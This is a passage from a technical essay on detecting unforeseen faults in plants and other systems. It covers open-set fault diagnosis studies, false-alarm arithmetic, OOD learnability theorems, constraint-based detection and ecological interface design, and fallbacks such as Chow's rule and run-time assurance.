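If the readings follow a normal distribution, 99% of ordinary cases have a T² below about 6.6 and an SPE below about 0.27. The exceptionally busy day exceeds the T² limit and the disagreement between the flows exceeds the SPE limit, but only the disagreement suggests a leak or a faulty meter.

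SPE works here because the past data contain the relation between the two flows. Engineers can also take such relations from physical laws, as the next section describes. A relation that comes only from data may only reflect how the plant is usually run, in which case a harmless change of routine will break it.

### Rejecting unknown faults in a plant with several operating modes

The same fault can look different when a plant changes its product or production rate. Examples of the fault then form separate clusters, and their overall average may fall between the clusters, where there are no examples. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) describes an open-set system for such plants.

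A neural network converts each window of readings into features and chooses a label. For every label, a clustering method divides the correctly classified training examples into as many groups as there are operating modes. The system then takes the Mahalanobis distance d from a new input to the nearest cluster of its predicted label and compares it with the largest distances in the training data. It does this with a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians often fit to extreme values:

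q = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

During training, the system sets τ, λ and κ separately for each cluster. If the rejection probability q exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the label and reports an unknown fault. With τ = 3, λ = 1 and κ = 2, a distance of 4 gives q = 63% and a distance of 5 gives 98%, so a threshold of 95% would reject only the second input. Despite its name, q estimates the share of the most distant familiar examples that would lie closer than the input, not the probability that the fault is new.

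Li and colleagues tested the system on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, in six pairs of operating modes. They trained it on normal operation and 12 faults, and withheld one other fault at a time: the loss of a feed, random variation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, or a fault whose cause the benchmark lists as "unknown". The system correctly labelled or rejected 98.0% of samples on average. It accepted 1.3% of the new-fault samples as familiar and rejected 1.1% of the familiar ones.

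The largest class probability was the best of six older scores, with an average accuracy of 82.9%. Its accuracy depended heavily on which fault was withheld, at 92–95% for the feed loss but from 57% to 93% for the fault of unknown cause. Familiar samples made up roughly 57% of the test set, so an accuracy of 57% meant it missed nearly every sample of the new fault.

Replacing the clusters with a single centre for each label lowered average accuracy to 89.9%, and to 56.5% in one test. The researchers also tested their system on a real facility with a heating and a cooling circuit, withholding examples of either a blocked pump or a blocked pipe. It reached 99.7% there, while the largest class probability reached only 22.8%. ViM, one of the older scores, reached 99.5% at the facility after averaging only 73.9% on the simulated chemical plant, so a score's result in one plant is evidently a poor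 guide to how well it will work in another.

The low rate of false rejections may not hold in practice. The data for each familiar fault seem to come from one long simulated run per mode, with samples from that run split between training and testing, which is close to the mistake that Vieira and colleagues described for bearings. The test also used only the operating modes in the training data, and the system might well classify a familiar fault as unknown if it occurred in a new mode.

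### An unknown fault made of known ones

In *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026) changed the operating conditions as well as the faults. They trained a system on bearings at one speed or load and tested it at another.

Their system represents each known class by a central point in its feature space. For a new input, d₁ is the distance to the nearest centre, d₂ is the distance to the second nearest, and σ is the typical spread of the predicted class. The system reports an unknown fault if either

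d₁/d₂ > 0.3 or d₁ > 3σ.

The first condition rejects inputs that lie between two classes, and the second rejects inputs that are far from every class. With σ = 1, for example, an input with distances of 2 and 10 is accepted, one with distances of 2 and 5 fails the first condition, and one with distances of 4 and 20 fails the second.

The researchers reported an H-score, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the accuracy on known classes and b is the accuracy on unknown ones. A system with 99% accuracy on known classes and 60% on unknown ones would score about 75%, so weakness in rejecting new faults lowers the score even when accuracy on old ones is high.

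In the Case Western Reserve University dataset, the withheld classes were faults in other parts of the bearing or of other sizes, so some were only new severities of a known fault. The system scored between 94.6% and 98.5% in eight tests. For the Paderborn University dataset, the researchers trained the system on normal bearings and bearings with damage to either the inner or outer ring, and used bearings with combined damage as the unknown fault. Scores ranged from 79.7% to 98.8%. The lowest score came when the force on the bearing rose from 400 to 1,000 newtons, though the best competing method reached only 65.1% in that test.

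The combined fault tests whether the system withholds a label when two known labels are each half right. This is useful because a half-right label could send a repair crew to the wrong part. But it is a limited test of novelty detection, since a combination may well lie between the two single faults in feature space, where the first condition is most likely to detect it. A crack in another component, or a fault that hides another, may lie elsewhere.

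Labelling a reading "unknown" is also less helpful to a maintenance engineer than identifying the damage. When a reading reflects both inner and outer damage, separate detectors for each fault, like the ones Shin and colleagues built, might identify both.

Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 by comparing H-scores on three of the Paderborn tests, which contained the combined fault. They therefore used data from the supposedly unknown fault to set the rule for recognising unknown faults, so the scores on the Paderborn dataset may be somewhat too high.

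### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 10 windows in a million contain a new event, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over a million windows, it will raise 9.5 true alarms on average and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 5,300 is true. If the tank produces one window a minute, a million windows take just under two years, and operators get a false alarm every 20 minutes on average.

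A false-alarm rate of 5% is common in research on detectors. Researchers often compare them at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so the other 5% are false alarms.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are new, c the share of new inputs that the detector catches and a its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)a).

Li and colleagues put every sample of the withheld fault into the test set but only a tenth of the familiar samples, so new faults made up roughly 43% of the test set. With that proportion and their error rates, more than 98% of rejections are correct. If new faults made up 10 windows in a million, about one rejection in 1,100 would be correct at the same error rates.

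The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 for half of the alarms to be true. Showing that a detector achieves this rate would take about 315,000 independent familiar windows with no false alarms, by the 3/n rule for tests without failures.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before responding. If each window had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0125%. But the tank's ten-minute windows overlap, so one odd reading can affect ten of them. Windows that don't overlap wouldn't share readings, but the third alarm would come at least 20 minutes after the first, and the tank is empty after 15 minutes.

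A high false-alarm rate may be tolerable if the response is minor, such as checking a gauge again, but it is much harder to accept if every alarm stops the plant.

### What the learnability theorems prove

Fang and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could learn, from familiar examples alone, to recognise any new inputs. They define the problem as "learnable" only if the algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error possible for that type of model as the number of training examples grows. The rate of improvement must also hold for every pair of familiar and new distributions under consideration.

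The training examples are assumed to be independent draws, and familiar inputs are assumed to follow the same distribution in use as in training. Both assumptions make detection easier than it would be in a real plant, where instruments age and operating conditions drift. The algorithm is trained only on familiar inputs and is not given α, the share of later inputs that will be new.

Detection fails under this definition if new and familiar inputs can overlap. For example, when the tank has a ruptured inlet pipe and a frozen gauge, the instruments show the same readings as in normal running. If these are the only readings that ever occur, a detector that always accepts them is wrong in a share α of cases, and one that always rejects them is wrong in a share 1 − α. The better choice depends on whether α is above one half, and the logs contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues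 use arguments of this kind to prove that no algorithm can learn to detect all possible new inputs, unless it has only one rule to choose from for accepting and rejecting inputs.

Their second impossibility result applies when new and familiar inputs never coincide. Suppose the logs include levels of 2.98 and 3.00 metres but not 2.99. The missing level might be normal or might occur only during some new event, and the logs are consistent with both. The proof covers models of limited flexibility, which generally include neural networks of a fixed size. It requires that the models can reject any given input and that there is no limit on how many inputs they can accept.

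Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on flexibility and let the amount of data needed vary from one distribution to another. Detection was still not learnable in general, but it became learnable when they assumed a known minimum distance τ between familiar and new inputs. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. They also found that detection is learnable without such a gap if the familiar or the new inputs follow a sufficiently smooth distribution. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark data have similarly favourable properties.

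Designers cannot check the assumption that new events will produce readings at least a minimum distance from normal ones, because nobody has seen those events yet. At a tank, for example, the assumption holds if a meter suddenly reports litres instead of cubic metres. It fails if there is a rupture while the gauge is frozen, because the readings are then identical to normal ones.

Fang and colleagues show that a large enough network can learn to separate new inputs from familiar ones, however close they are, if the two never coincide and only finitely many inputs are possible. Digital instruments have finitely many possible readings, but the combinations are too numerous for the result to help much in practice. Ten minutes of readings from three instruments, taken once a minute with 100 possible values each, allow 10⁶⁰ combinations.

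*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random new one. AUC involves no threshold, so a badly placed threshold cannot be the only problem. AUC also does not depend on how common new inputs are, so when they are rare, a detector with an excellent AUC can still raise thousands of false alarms for each true one.

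The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of new event, but a detector may still catch a particular event at a particular plant. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers need different algorithms for different situations.

### Unusual network traffic

Novelty detectors have had a long practical trial in computer networks. Conventional intrusion detectors look for the signatures of known attacks, so they miss zero-day attacks, which exploit weaknesses the defenders do not yet know about. A detector that looks for unusual traffic might catch these attacks, but Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed in *Outside the Closed World* that network operators rarely used such detectors, despite many years of research.

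"Outside the Closed World: On Using Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection" argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to past examples than at finding things without precedent. Normal network traffic also varies enormously. A shop's recommendation system does little harm when it suggests the wrong book, but in intrusion detection an analyst has to investigate every false alarm, and one missed attack can do serious damage.

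Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap between what a detector reports and what operators need to know. An alarm means that traffic is unusual, but not necessarily that it is an attack. A computer that suddenly sends large files abroad at night may have an intruder, or its owner may have started a new backup service. Whether the activity counts as an attack can depend on the organisation's rules, which are not in the traffic data. Conversely, an intruder with a stolen password may behave like an ordinary employee and raise no alarm.

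More recent systems try to interpret some of what an unusual event means. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026), a paper on networks of connected devices, describes detectors that add context to traffic data, language models that infer what kind of threat the data may indicate, and methods that explain an alarm to the operator. It also warns that language models may be poorly suited to raw device data.

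An explanation can save an analyst time by pointing to the readings that raised the score. But a system that explains a new attack using what it learned from old ones may produce a plausible account of the wrong attack. The tank's classifier makes this mistake when it labels the double fault a pump trip, and a fluent explanation could make the mistake harder to notice.

### Who chooses the unknown events

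Anyone who builds a test of unknown events has to choose the events, and has therefore anticipated them. This is especially clear in the Tennessee Eastman plant, where Li and colleagues used four faults that the benchmark lists as "unknown". They trained their system on three and withheld the fourth, but all four were already in the simulator. The combined bearing fault was also a category in a published dataset.

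Withholding a fault from the training data is still a fair test of whether a detector can recognise something it wasn't trained on. It would also be a fair test of unanticipated events if the faults people leave out of simulators resembled the ones they include, but they may not. People probably think first of faults with clear causes and visible effects, which should be easier to detect than the ones they overlook.

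Designers can make the test harder by withholding every fault in turn instead of a chosen few, or by fixing the detector and its threshold before a separate team picks the test events. That team will find some events that the designers missed, but only ones that somebody could imagine.

The remaining way to test a finished detector is to leave it running and record how it responds to real surprises. COVID-19 was such a test for hospital systems. This method avoids the problem of testers choosing the events, but evidence accumulates slowly. If a detector raised an alarm for all of the first ten surprises, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be 26%, and that bound holds only if later surprises are similar in kind to the first ten.

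## Recognising new events by the constraints they break

The tank's designers know, without relying on past data, that water flowing in must either flow out or stay in the tank. This is a constraint, a relation between variables that holds while the process works as intended. If the readings break it, something is wrong with the plant, the instruments or the designers' understanding of them, even if nobody anticipated the event that caused it.

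The pump trip with the frozen gauge breaks this constraint because the level reading stays the same while water flows out and none flows in. An operator or a simple program could notice this without having seen an example of the double fault or any other fault.

### The argument from Risø

After the accident at Three Mile Island, control-room designers commonly selected a set of events and worked out what information operators would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen object that this method cannot, by definition, cover events that nobody anticipated. Their alternative comes from an early engineering analysis at Risø and has four steps:

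1. Designers build a plant in a certain way for a certain purpose, so certain relations hold between its variables while it works correctly.
2. A fault changes how the plant works, so at least one of these relations stops holding.
3. Operators can therefore detect a fault by noticing a broken relation, provided they can see every variable in it.
4. Nobody knows in advance which relation a fault will break, so operators need to see all the constraints that matter to the plant's goals.

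Constraints are much easier to list than faults. A single water balance for the tank covers leaks, overflows, frozen gauges and faulty meters of every size, and most combinations of them.

Conservation of mass holds in every state of a plant, but many relations that operators rely on hold only in some states. At Three Mile Island, the crew treated one of these, the relation between the pressurizer level and the amount of coolant, as if it always held.

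Vicente and Rasmussen take "operating normally" to mean that the constraints hold, so a fault must break a constraint almost by definition. But a fault can lie dormant. If the tank had a spare pump with a seized motor, every relation among the running parts would hold until somebody tried to start the spare.

Checking one constraint is rarely enough. An ordinary pump trip satisfies the water balance, because nothing flows in, 2 cubic metres a minute flow out, and the level falls by exactly the expected amount. The trip breaks a different constraint, that a pump which is switched on should deliver water.

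Operators also see only the plant's readings. If the inlet pipe ruptures while the gauge is frozen, the readings still satisfy the balance even though the water in the tank does not. The readings break the balance when the road tanker tops up the tank, although nothing is wrong, because the equation omits the hatch.

Vicente and Rasmussen accept that designers can only use the constraints they know, so the method works only as far as they understand the system they are building. In effect, designers must list every constraint instead of every fault. This is a big improvement for a plant that follows a handful of physical laws, but a designer can still leave a constraint out.

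### A litre and a half goes missing

The arithmetic is easier in a small laboratory tank. According to its meters, 10 litres flow in each minute and 8 flow out, so the volume should rise by 2 litres a minute. The level gauge shows a rise of only 0.5. The residual, the difference between the predicted and the measured value, is

r = (inflow − outflow) − rise in volume = (10 − 8) − 0.5 = 1.5 litres a minute.

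So something is wrong, but the residual does not show what. The same residual could come from a tank leaking 1.5 litres a minute, an inflow meter reading 1.5 litres too high, an outflow meter reading 1.5 litres too low, or a gauge showing too small a rise.

More constraints can separate some of these explanations. Suppose the tank has a pump at the inlet and another at the outlet, and each pump's speed determines how much water it moves. The designer can then compare each flow meter's reading with the flow expected from its pump's speed.

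| Fault (litres a minute) | Water balance residual | Inflow meter minus pump prediction | Outflow meter minus pump prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank leaks 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gauge shows a rise 1.5 too small | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflow meter reads 1.5 too high | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Outflow meter reads 1.5 too low | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Worn inlet pump delivers 1.5 too little | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The extra relations identify a bad flow meter, but a leak and a bad gauge still produce the same pattern of residuals. A second gauge would distinguish them, and so would checking the floor for water. The pattern is useful even for a fault that is not in the table. If somebody were siphoning water out of the tank, the residuals would match those of a leak, and an operator who went to look for a leak would find the siphon.

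Two faults can also cancel each other out. Suppose the tank leaks 1.5 litres a minute while the inflow meter reads 1.5 litres a minute too low. The meters show 8.5 in and 8 out, and the volume rises by 0.5, so the water balance has a residual of zero. The inlet pump's speed still implies an inflow of 10 litres a minute, which reveals the meter's error. Correcting the inflow reading then leaves a residual of 1.5, which reveals the leak.

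Unrelated faults are unlikely to cancel exactly, and they stop cancelling as soon as one changes size. A frozen gauge is a worse problem because it can hide a loss of any size while inflow and outflow are equal.

### Residuals in automatic systems

Control engineers were already automating this kind of comparison when Vicente and Rasmussen wrote. A program compares the predictions of a mathematical model of the plant with the measurements and examines the differences, called residuals, for signs of a fault. The engineers wanted such programs to detect, diagnose and compensate for faults, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen wanted to leave all three tasks to the operator and improve the display.

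Real residuals are never exactly zero, so a program needs a threshold. Suppose the random errors in the laboratory tank have a standard deviation of 0.1 litres a minute for each flow meter and 0.2 litres for each volume reading. A residual calculated over one minute uses two flow readings and two volume readings, so its standard deviation is

√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.32 litres a minute.

With a threshold of three standard deviations, about 0.95, the program would usually catch the 1.5-litre leak. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it would also raise about four false alarms a day from one constraint that it checks every minute, and about 70 a day from 18 similar constraints. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations, about 1.58, would cut this to about one false alarm every two months across all 18, but the program would then miss the leak about as often as it caught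 it. Measuring over two minutes solves this problem because it lowers the standard deviation to 0.17 and the five-deviation threshold to 0.87.

This looks much better than a novelty detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, but it depends on the errors staying normally distributed out to five standard deviations, which can be guaranteed for few real instruments. Averaging also doesn't reduce systematic errors. An inflow meter that always reads 2% high adds 0.2 litres a minute to the residual however long the program waits. If the designer widens the threshold to allow for this, a leak of the same size could lose 288 litres a day without setting off an alarm. Vicente and Rasmussen make the general point that some deviation will appear even in normal operation, because sensors are noisy and no model is exact.

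Constraints can also help locate faults in digital circuits. Vicente and Rasmussen describe a program by Davis, published in 1984, that diagnosed such circuits without a list of possible faults. It calculated the expected values from knowledge of how the circuit should work, then looked for mismatches with the measured values.

A small circuit shows how such reasoning can work. One component adds 3 and 4 and sends the result to two others. One of these doubles it, so its output should be 14, and the other adds 5, so its output should be 12. If the actual outputs are 16 and 12, the first adder is probably fine, because an error there would normally have changed both outputs. The doubling component is probably faulty, and a program can infer this even if nobody foresaw how it would fail. The method does need a correct diagram. If stray solder joined two wires that the diagram shows as separate,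 the program would be reasoning about the wrong circuit.

Machine learning is useful where nobody can write down the equations. A learned model could predict the inflow from the pump's speed, the supply voltage and the water temperature, and the difference between its prediction and the meter reading would serve as a residual. The method then depends on past data again, because the prediction is reliable only in situations like those in the logs.

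Designers can also combine the two approaches, using the water balance for the main prediction and a learned correction for evaporation and meter errors. The correction has to stay small and change slowly, or not at all. If a designer retrained it every month on recent readings, it would gradually learn to include a slow leak in the prediction, and the residual would return to zero while the tank was still leaking.

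A separate alarm for large residuals is better than giving the residual to the tank's fault classifier as an extra input. The water balance holds during normal running, pump trips and stuck valves, so the residual is close to zero throughout the logs. Training on those logs would leave the classifier's response to a large residual undetermined.

The constraint also has to be one whose violation matters for the decision, unlike gradient-wind balance in the cyclone experiment.

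### Five levels of description

A large plant has far more constraints than the tank, and showing them all as equations on a screen would not help anyone. Vicente and Rasmussen organise the constraints with the abstraction hierarchy, which Rasmussen developed in the 1970s to describe the same plant at several levels. The number of levels depends on the kind of system, and five have proved useful for process plants.

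| Level | What it describes | At the tank | Sign of a broken constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Supply 2 cubic metres a minute | Outflow drops to 1 |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Inflow minus outflow equals the change in volume | Level stays at 3 metres with no inflow |
| Generalised function | The basic functions of the plant | Pumping, storing and releasing water | Pump runs but no water moves |
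| Physical function | The components and their connections | Pump capacity, valve range, pipe layout | Open valve passes half the expected flow |
| Physical form | Appearance and location of the components | Where the pump, pipes and tank stand | Water on the floor under the inlet pipe |

Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works. Operators can use these levels to narrow a search. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example, someone repairing a television first works out which function has failed, such as the power supply, and then examines only the components that serve it. They cite studies in which programmers, chess players, electronics technicians and nuclear operators solved problems in roughly this way, moving from the overall function to the details. They warn that research on experts had rarely defined its "hierarchies" precisely enough to show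 that expert knowledge has this exact structure.

A fault that is invisible at one level can be obvious at another. Suppose scale slowly blocks the tank's outlet valve. The controller opens the valve further to keep the outflow at 2 cubic metres a minute, so the plant still fulfils its purpose and the water balance still holds. Only the relation between the valve's opening and its flow has changed. Automatic controllers hid faults in this way in the distillation plant that Hartung and colleagues studied. An operator who could compare the valve's opening with its flow might notice the fault before the valve reached its limit.

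### Ecological interface design

Vicente and Rasmussen call their approach to displays "ecological interface design". *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to the work of the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people use what they see around them to guide their movements. A driver can see the road, but a control room operator cannot see mass or energy, so the designer has to make them visible.

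The approach has three principles, one for each of Rasmussen's levels of skill, rules and knowledge. At the skill level, operators should be able to act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's pointer, and the display should group small details into larger shapes, just as practice groups small movements into larger ones. At the rule level, each cue on the display should consistently correspond to one constraint of the process. At the knowledge level, the display should show the plant as an abstraction hierarchy, so that operators reasoning through a problem do not have to keep the whole network of causes in their heads.

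The rule about cues would have mattered most at Three Mile Island. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that operators should have been able to see directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions, instead of inferring the state of the system from the pressurizer level. They mention a display by Leo Beltracchi that does something similar by plotting the plant's heat cycle on axes of temperature and entropy.

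One argument for pictures is that people make different errors when they look than when they calculate. In an early experiment by Egon Brunswik, people judged an object's size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the calculated answers varied over ten times as much as the estimates by eye. Those estimates were usually slightly wrong, which is probably better in a control room than being exactly right most of the time and occasionally far off.

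But pictures can also mislead. Vicente and Rasmussen cite a study of management decisions in which people with an incomplete decision tree did worse than people with no diagram, because they assumed that the tree showed everything important. In another study, control engineers treated a process as though its parts were connected the way the screen suggested. Vicente and Rasmussen use these results to criticise conventional displays, but the results apply equally to an ecological display whose designer has left out a constraint. An operator might trust that display more because it looks complete.

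### The DURESS experiment

In his doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente (1991) tested the principle about reasoning. He found no earlier experiment that had compared a display built on the abstraction hierarchy with any other kind. He used DURESS, a simulated plant with two pumps, six valves and two heated reservoirs. Operators of a real plant like this would have to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while supplying enough water to meet demand.

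One display showed 16 variables: the component settings and the temperature, volume and demand for each reservoir. The other added 18 variables describing how the plant was functioning, such as flow rates and the energy stored in each reservoir. It drew each water balance as a kind of funnel, with inflow at the top, outflow at the bottom and volume at the side. A line joined the ends of the inflow and outflow bars, and its slope showed how fast the volume should change. During a leak, the volume would not change at the rate the slope implied.

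*Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) lists nine pairs of relations that hold in DURESS at any single moment, such as the one between a reservoir's energy, volume and temperature. A leak breaks only the balance over time. The listed relations still hold because the escaping water takes its share of the energy with it. A snapshot of the plant would therefore look normal, however many variables it contained, so operators need to see how the readings are changing.

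The participants were 24 graduate students, 12 in mechanical or nuclear engineering and 12 who had never been enrolled in a science or engineering degree. Each used both displays over four sessions and 40 scenarios. Each scenario lasted 25 to 30 seconds. The screen then went blank, and the participant entered the final values of all 34 variables from memory and explained what had happened.

Half of the scenarios were physically impossible, because Vicente had mixed the movements of variables from different runs. The rest showed steady running, an ordinary change in volume, a leaking reservoir, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water. Participants knew a fault was possible but not which faults to expect. They had no training in diagnosis or feedback on their answers, so they had to work out what was happening from the display and their knowledge of physics.

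Vicente analysed the second session with each display. At the finest level of diagnosis, identifying the exact type of scenario, 11 of the 12 engineers did better with the fuller display. So did 7 of the 12 other students, which could easily be chance. A test of these counts suggested that the engineers benefited more. An analysis of variance on the scores found a strong overall advantage for the fuller display but no reliable difference in how much each group gained. Vicente gives more weight to the counts because the other students' scores varied so much that the variation could have hidden a difference between the groups.

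The memory results bear more directly on broken constraints. Vicente checked how well each person's remembered values fitted the nine pairs of relations. With the fuller display, the values fitted well when the scenario was possible and less well when it was impossible, as they should have. With the simpler display, they fitted about equally well in both cases. People seem to have filled in values that fitted the relations even when the plant's behaviour did not. Some of this was bound to happen, since the simpler display did not show the functional variables and participants had to derive them. But an operator who has to derive a flow from a valve setting is assuming that the valve works, and that assumption is false when the valve is blocked.

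### Is it just more information?

The better display also showed more information, which could explain its advantage. Vicente argues that extra information helps only if it relates to the plant's goals. Adding the current temperatures of major cities, for example, would add clutter without helping anyone. He also found that people who diagnosed scenarios better tended to remember the functional variables better, with a correlation of −0.41 between diagnosis and memory error at the coarsest level of diagnosis. For the physical variables, the correlation was −0.20, which was not statistically significant.

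The reply is right about city temperatures, but it doesn't answer most of the objection. It supports showing flows and energies, but it doesn't show that the funnels or the five levels helped, because nobody saw the same 34 values in a plain table. The correlations are weak support too, since with 24 people a gap between −0.41 and −0.20 could easily arise by chance. The fuller display also improved memory for the functional variables even in the impossible scenarios, where there was no working plant to understand, so at least part of that advantage must come from seeing the values instead of having to derive them.

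This may not matter much to a plant's designer. If operators diagnose faults better when they can see the flows, it makes sense to show them, whatever the theory. The more practical worry is that experienced operators may benefit less, because the clearest gains went to engineers who had taken about five courses on heat and fluids, and Vicente notes that experienced operators are typically not theoretical experts.

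Watching for half a minute is also very different from running a plant. Later experiments lasted six months. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design*, studied how people acquire skill while using an ecological display over a long period. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports how participants dealt with routine and non-routine faults in DURESS II, an interactive version of the simulation in which they also started up, adjusted and shut down the plant. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, and the groups swapped displays at the end.

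Overall, people using the ecological display detected and compensated for faults faster, and diagnosed them more accurately. This is better evidence than the first experiment provided, because the participants knew the plant well and had to act on what they saw. But individuals differed substantially, so a comparison between groups depends partly on who was in each one. Borst, Visser and colleagues call the findings on skill and knowledge encouraging, but note that the six-month studies reported several limitations.

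Researchers who use the approach have also had doubts about it. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2015) write that many explorations, including their own, had led to usability concerns and misconceptions. They propose looking beyond the label and keeping the general lessons. They expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as engineers concentrate on displays that support "productive thinking". Their proposal seems sensible, since the experiments provide more evidence about what to display than about the theory.

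### Too few sensors, too few laws

A constraint is useful only if somebody measures the variables in it. Without a sensor for the position of the outlet valve, nobody can tell that the controller is compensating for a blockage. Vicente and Rasmussen suggest that designers can sometimes calculate a missing variable from the others. This works for control but makes detection harder. If the tank had no outflow meter, its designers could calculate the outflow from the inflow and the change in level. The water balance would then always hold, because they had used it to calculate the outflow, and a leak would appear as a higher outflow instead of breaking the balance.

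Other domains have sensors but few firm laws. A computer network has something like a conservation law, since a data packet that enters a router has to leave it, wait in it or be dropped, but an intruder with a stolen password doesn't break that law.

Vicente and Rasmussen count legal policies among the possible constraints, but people often break traffic rules without causing harm. A driver may cross a solid line to get around a parked van, or a pedestrian may cross away from the crosswalk because the road is empty. A system that raised an alarm at every broken rule would raise so many needless alarms that its users would dislike it, as they would a novelty detector with a 5% false-alarm rate.

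Physics does constrain the car itself. Van Paassen and colleagues describe Gibson's idea of a field of safe travel, the region ahead into which a car can move without a collision. The car's minimum stopping distance has to fit inside that field. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a one-second reaction and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop. If only 25 metres are clear, the constraint is broken whether the obstacle is a cow, a sofa or something nobody anticipated. A system that checks this constraint has a big advantage over one that has to classify the obstacle first.

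The moving edge of the field makes this difficult. In the Tempe crash, the woman was still outside the car's lane when the system first detected her, so the system needed to predict that she would enter the lane. No conservation law determines where a pedestrian will go. A designer could exclude from the field every place that a person might reach in time, but a car that followed this rule strictly would drive very slowly past every busy pavement.

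Pilots and drivers also use constraints to judge what their vehicle can do. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that diagnosis plays only a limited part on board a vehicle. After a mechanical failure, an aircraft's crew reconfigure its systems if necessary, manage what still works and look for somewhere to land, and they leave further diagnosis to mechanics. One of the displays in their paper draws the steepest climbs the aircraft can make against the terrain ahead. It would help a pilot judge whether the aircraft can clear a mountain, but not identify a fault, which is less urgent.

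## Acting safely before the event is understood

Operators who notice a broken constraint may have little time to find out why it broke. The tank, for example, can run dry in 15 minutes. Designers can prepare a fallback that works without a diagnosis. Closing the outlet valve keeps water in the tank whether the pump has tripped, the inlet pipe has ruptured or somebody upstream has shut the wrong valve.

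### Four kinds of fallback

A learned system abstains when it gives no answer for a particular input. If the tank's classifier abstained, the screen would show no label, but the water would keep flowing out. Abstaining helps only if some other action follows.

The system can hand control to a person, who needs enough time and information to decide. It can also switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified, so that the process keeps running, perhaps less efficiently. Finally, it can move the process to a safe state, in which it can wait without causing much harm. At the tank, this could mean stopping the pump and closing the outlet valve.

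Many systems combine stopping with asking a person. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, may stop at a confusing junction and ask a remote worker for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company's remote workers answer a car's questions but don't drive it, and that the car can use or reject their answers. The car has to wait somewhere until the reply arrives.

### Chow's rule

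C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out when such a machine should refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, abstaining costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If the best available answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p)L. The machine should therefore abstain when

(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

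If a wrong label at the tank carries a loss of 100 and abstaining carries a loss of 5, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 95%. The expected loss from answering is 10 at 90% confidence, which is worse than abstaining, and 2 at 98%, which is better.

The rule minimises the expected cost only if p is the true probability. Suppose the classifier reports 99% confidence in "pump trip" when the gauge is frozen. The rule gives an expected cost of 1 for answering, so the classifier answers. If that label is adequate in only 20% of such events, the true expected cost is 80, which is 16 times the cost of abstaining.

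The classifier's reported confidence can be accurate on average but far too high for a new event, and checking it against past results would probably not reveal the problem. Suppose the classifier has given 100,000 answers with 99% confidence and about 1,000 were wrong, as expected. If ten of those answers concerned new events and all ten were wrong, the total number of errors would still be about 1,000.

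Raising the penalty for errors doesn't solve this either. With L at 10,000, the threshold rises to 99.95%. The classifier would abstain on much of its routine work, and it could still be 99.99% confident in a wrong label. A novelty detector could override that confidence, but it would also produce the false alarms discussed earlier.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance monitors the state of the process, so it doesn't rely on the learned system's confidence. It consists of a monitor, a trusted backup controller and a condition for switching between the learned controller and the backup.

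Suppose the tank's designers let a learned controller operate the pump and the outlet valve to save electricity, but the level must never fall below 50 centimetres. They can't verify everything the learned controller might do. They can verify a backup that only closes the outlet valve, which takes 30 seconds. The system then works as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, the monitor reads the level.
2. It calculates how low the level could fall if the learned controller did the worst possible thing until the next check and the backup then took over.
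3. If the result is at least 50 centimetres, the learned controller stays in charge. Otherwise the backup takes over.

In the worst case, no water flows in and 2.5 cubic metres a minute flow out. The level then falls 4.2 centimetres before the next check and another 6.3 while the valve closes at a steady rate. If the gauge can read up to 2 centimetres too high, the total margin is about 12.5 centimetres, so the backup has to take over when the gauge shows about 63 centimetres.

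This works even if the learned controller issues random commands. It also works for many events nobody listed, because the monitor doesn't have to identify why the level is falling. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the designers' model of the tank, and each part depends on a different piece of it.

| Part | What it assumes | An event that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The gauge is accurate to 2 centimetres | The gauge freezes at 3 metres |
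| Backup controller | The valve closes in 30 seconds, and closing it is safe | The valve sticks, or the water was cooling a furnace |
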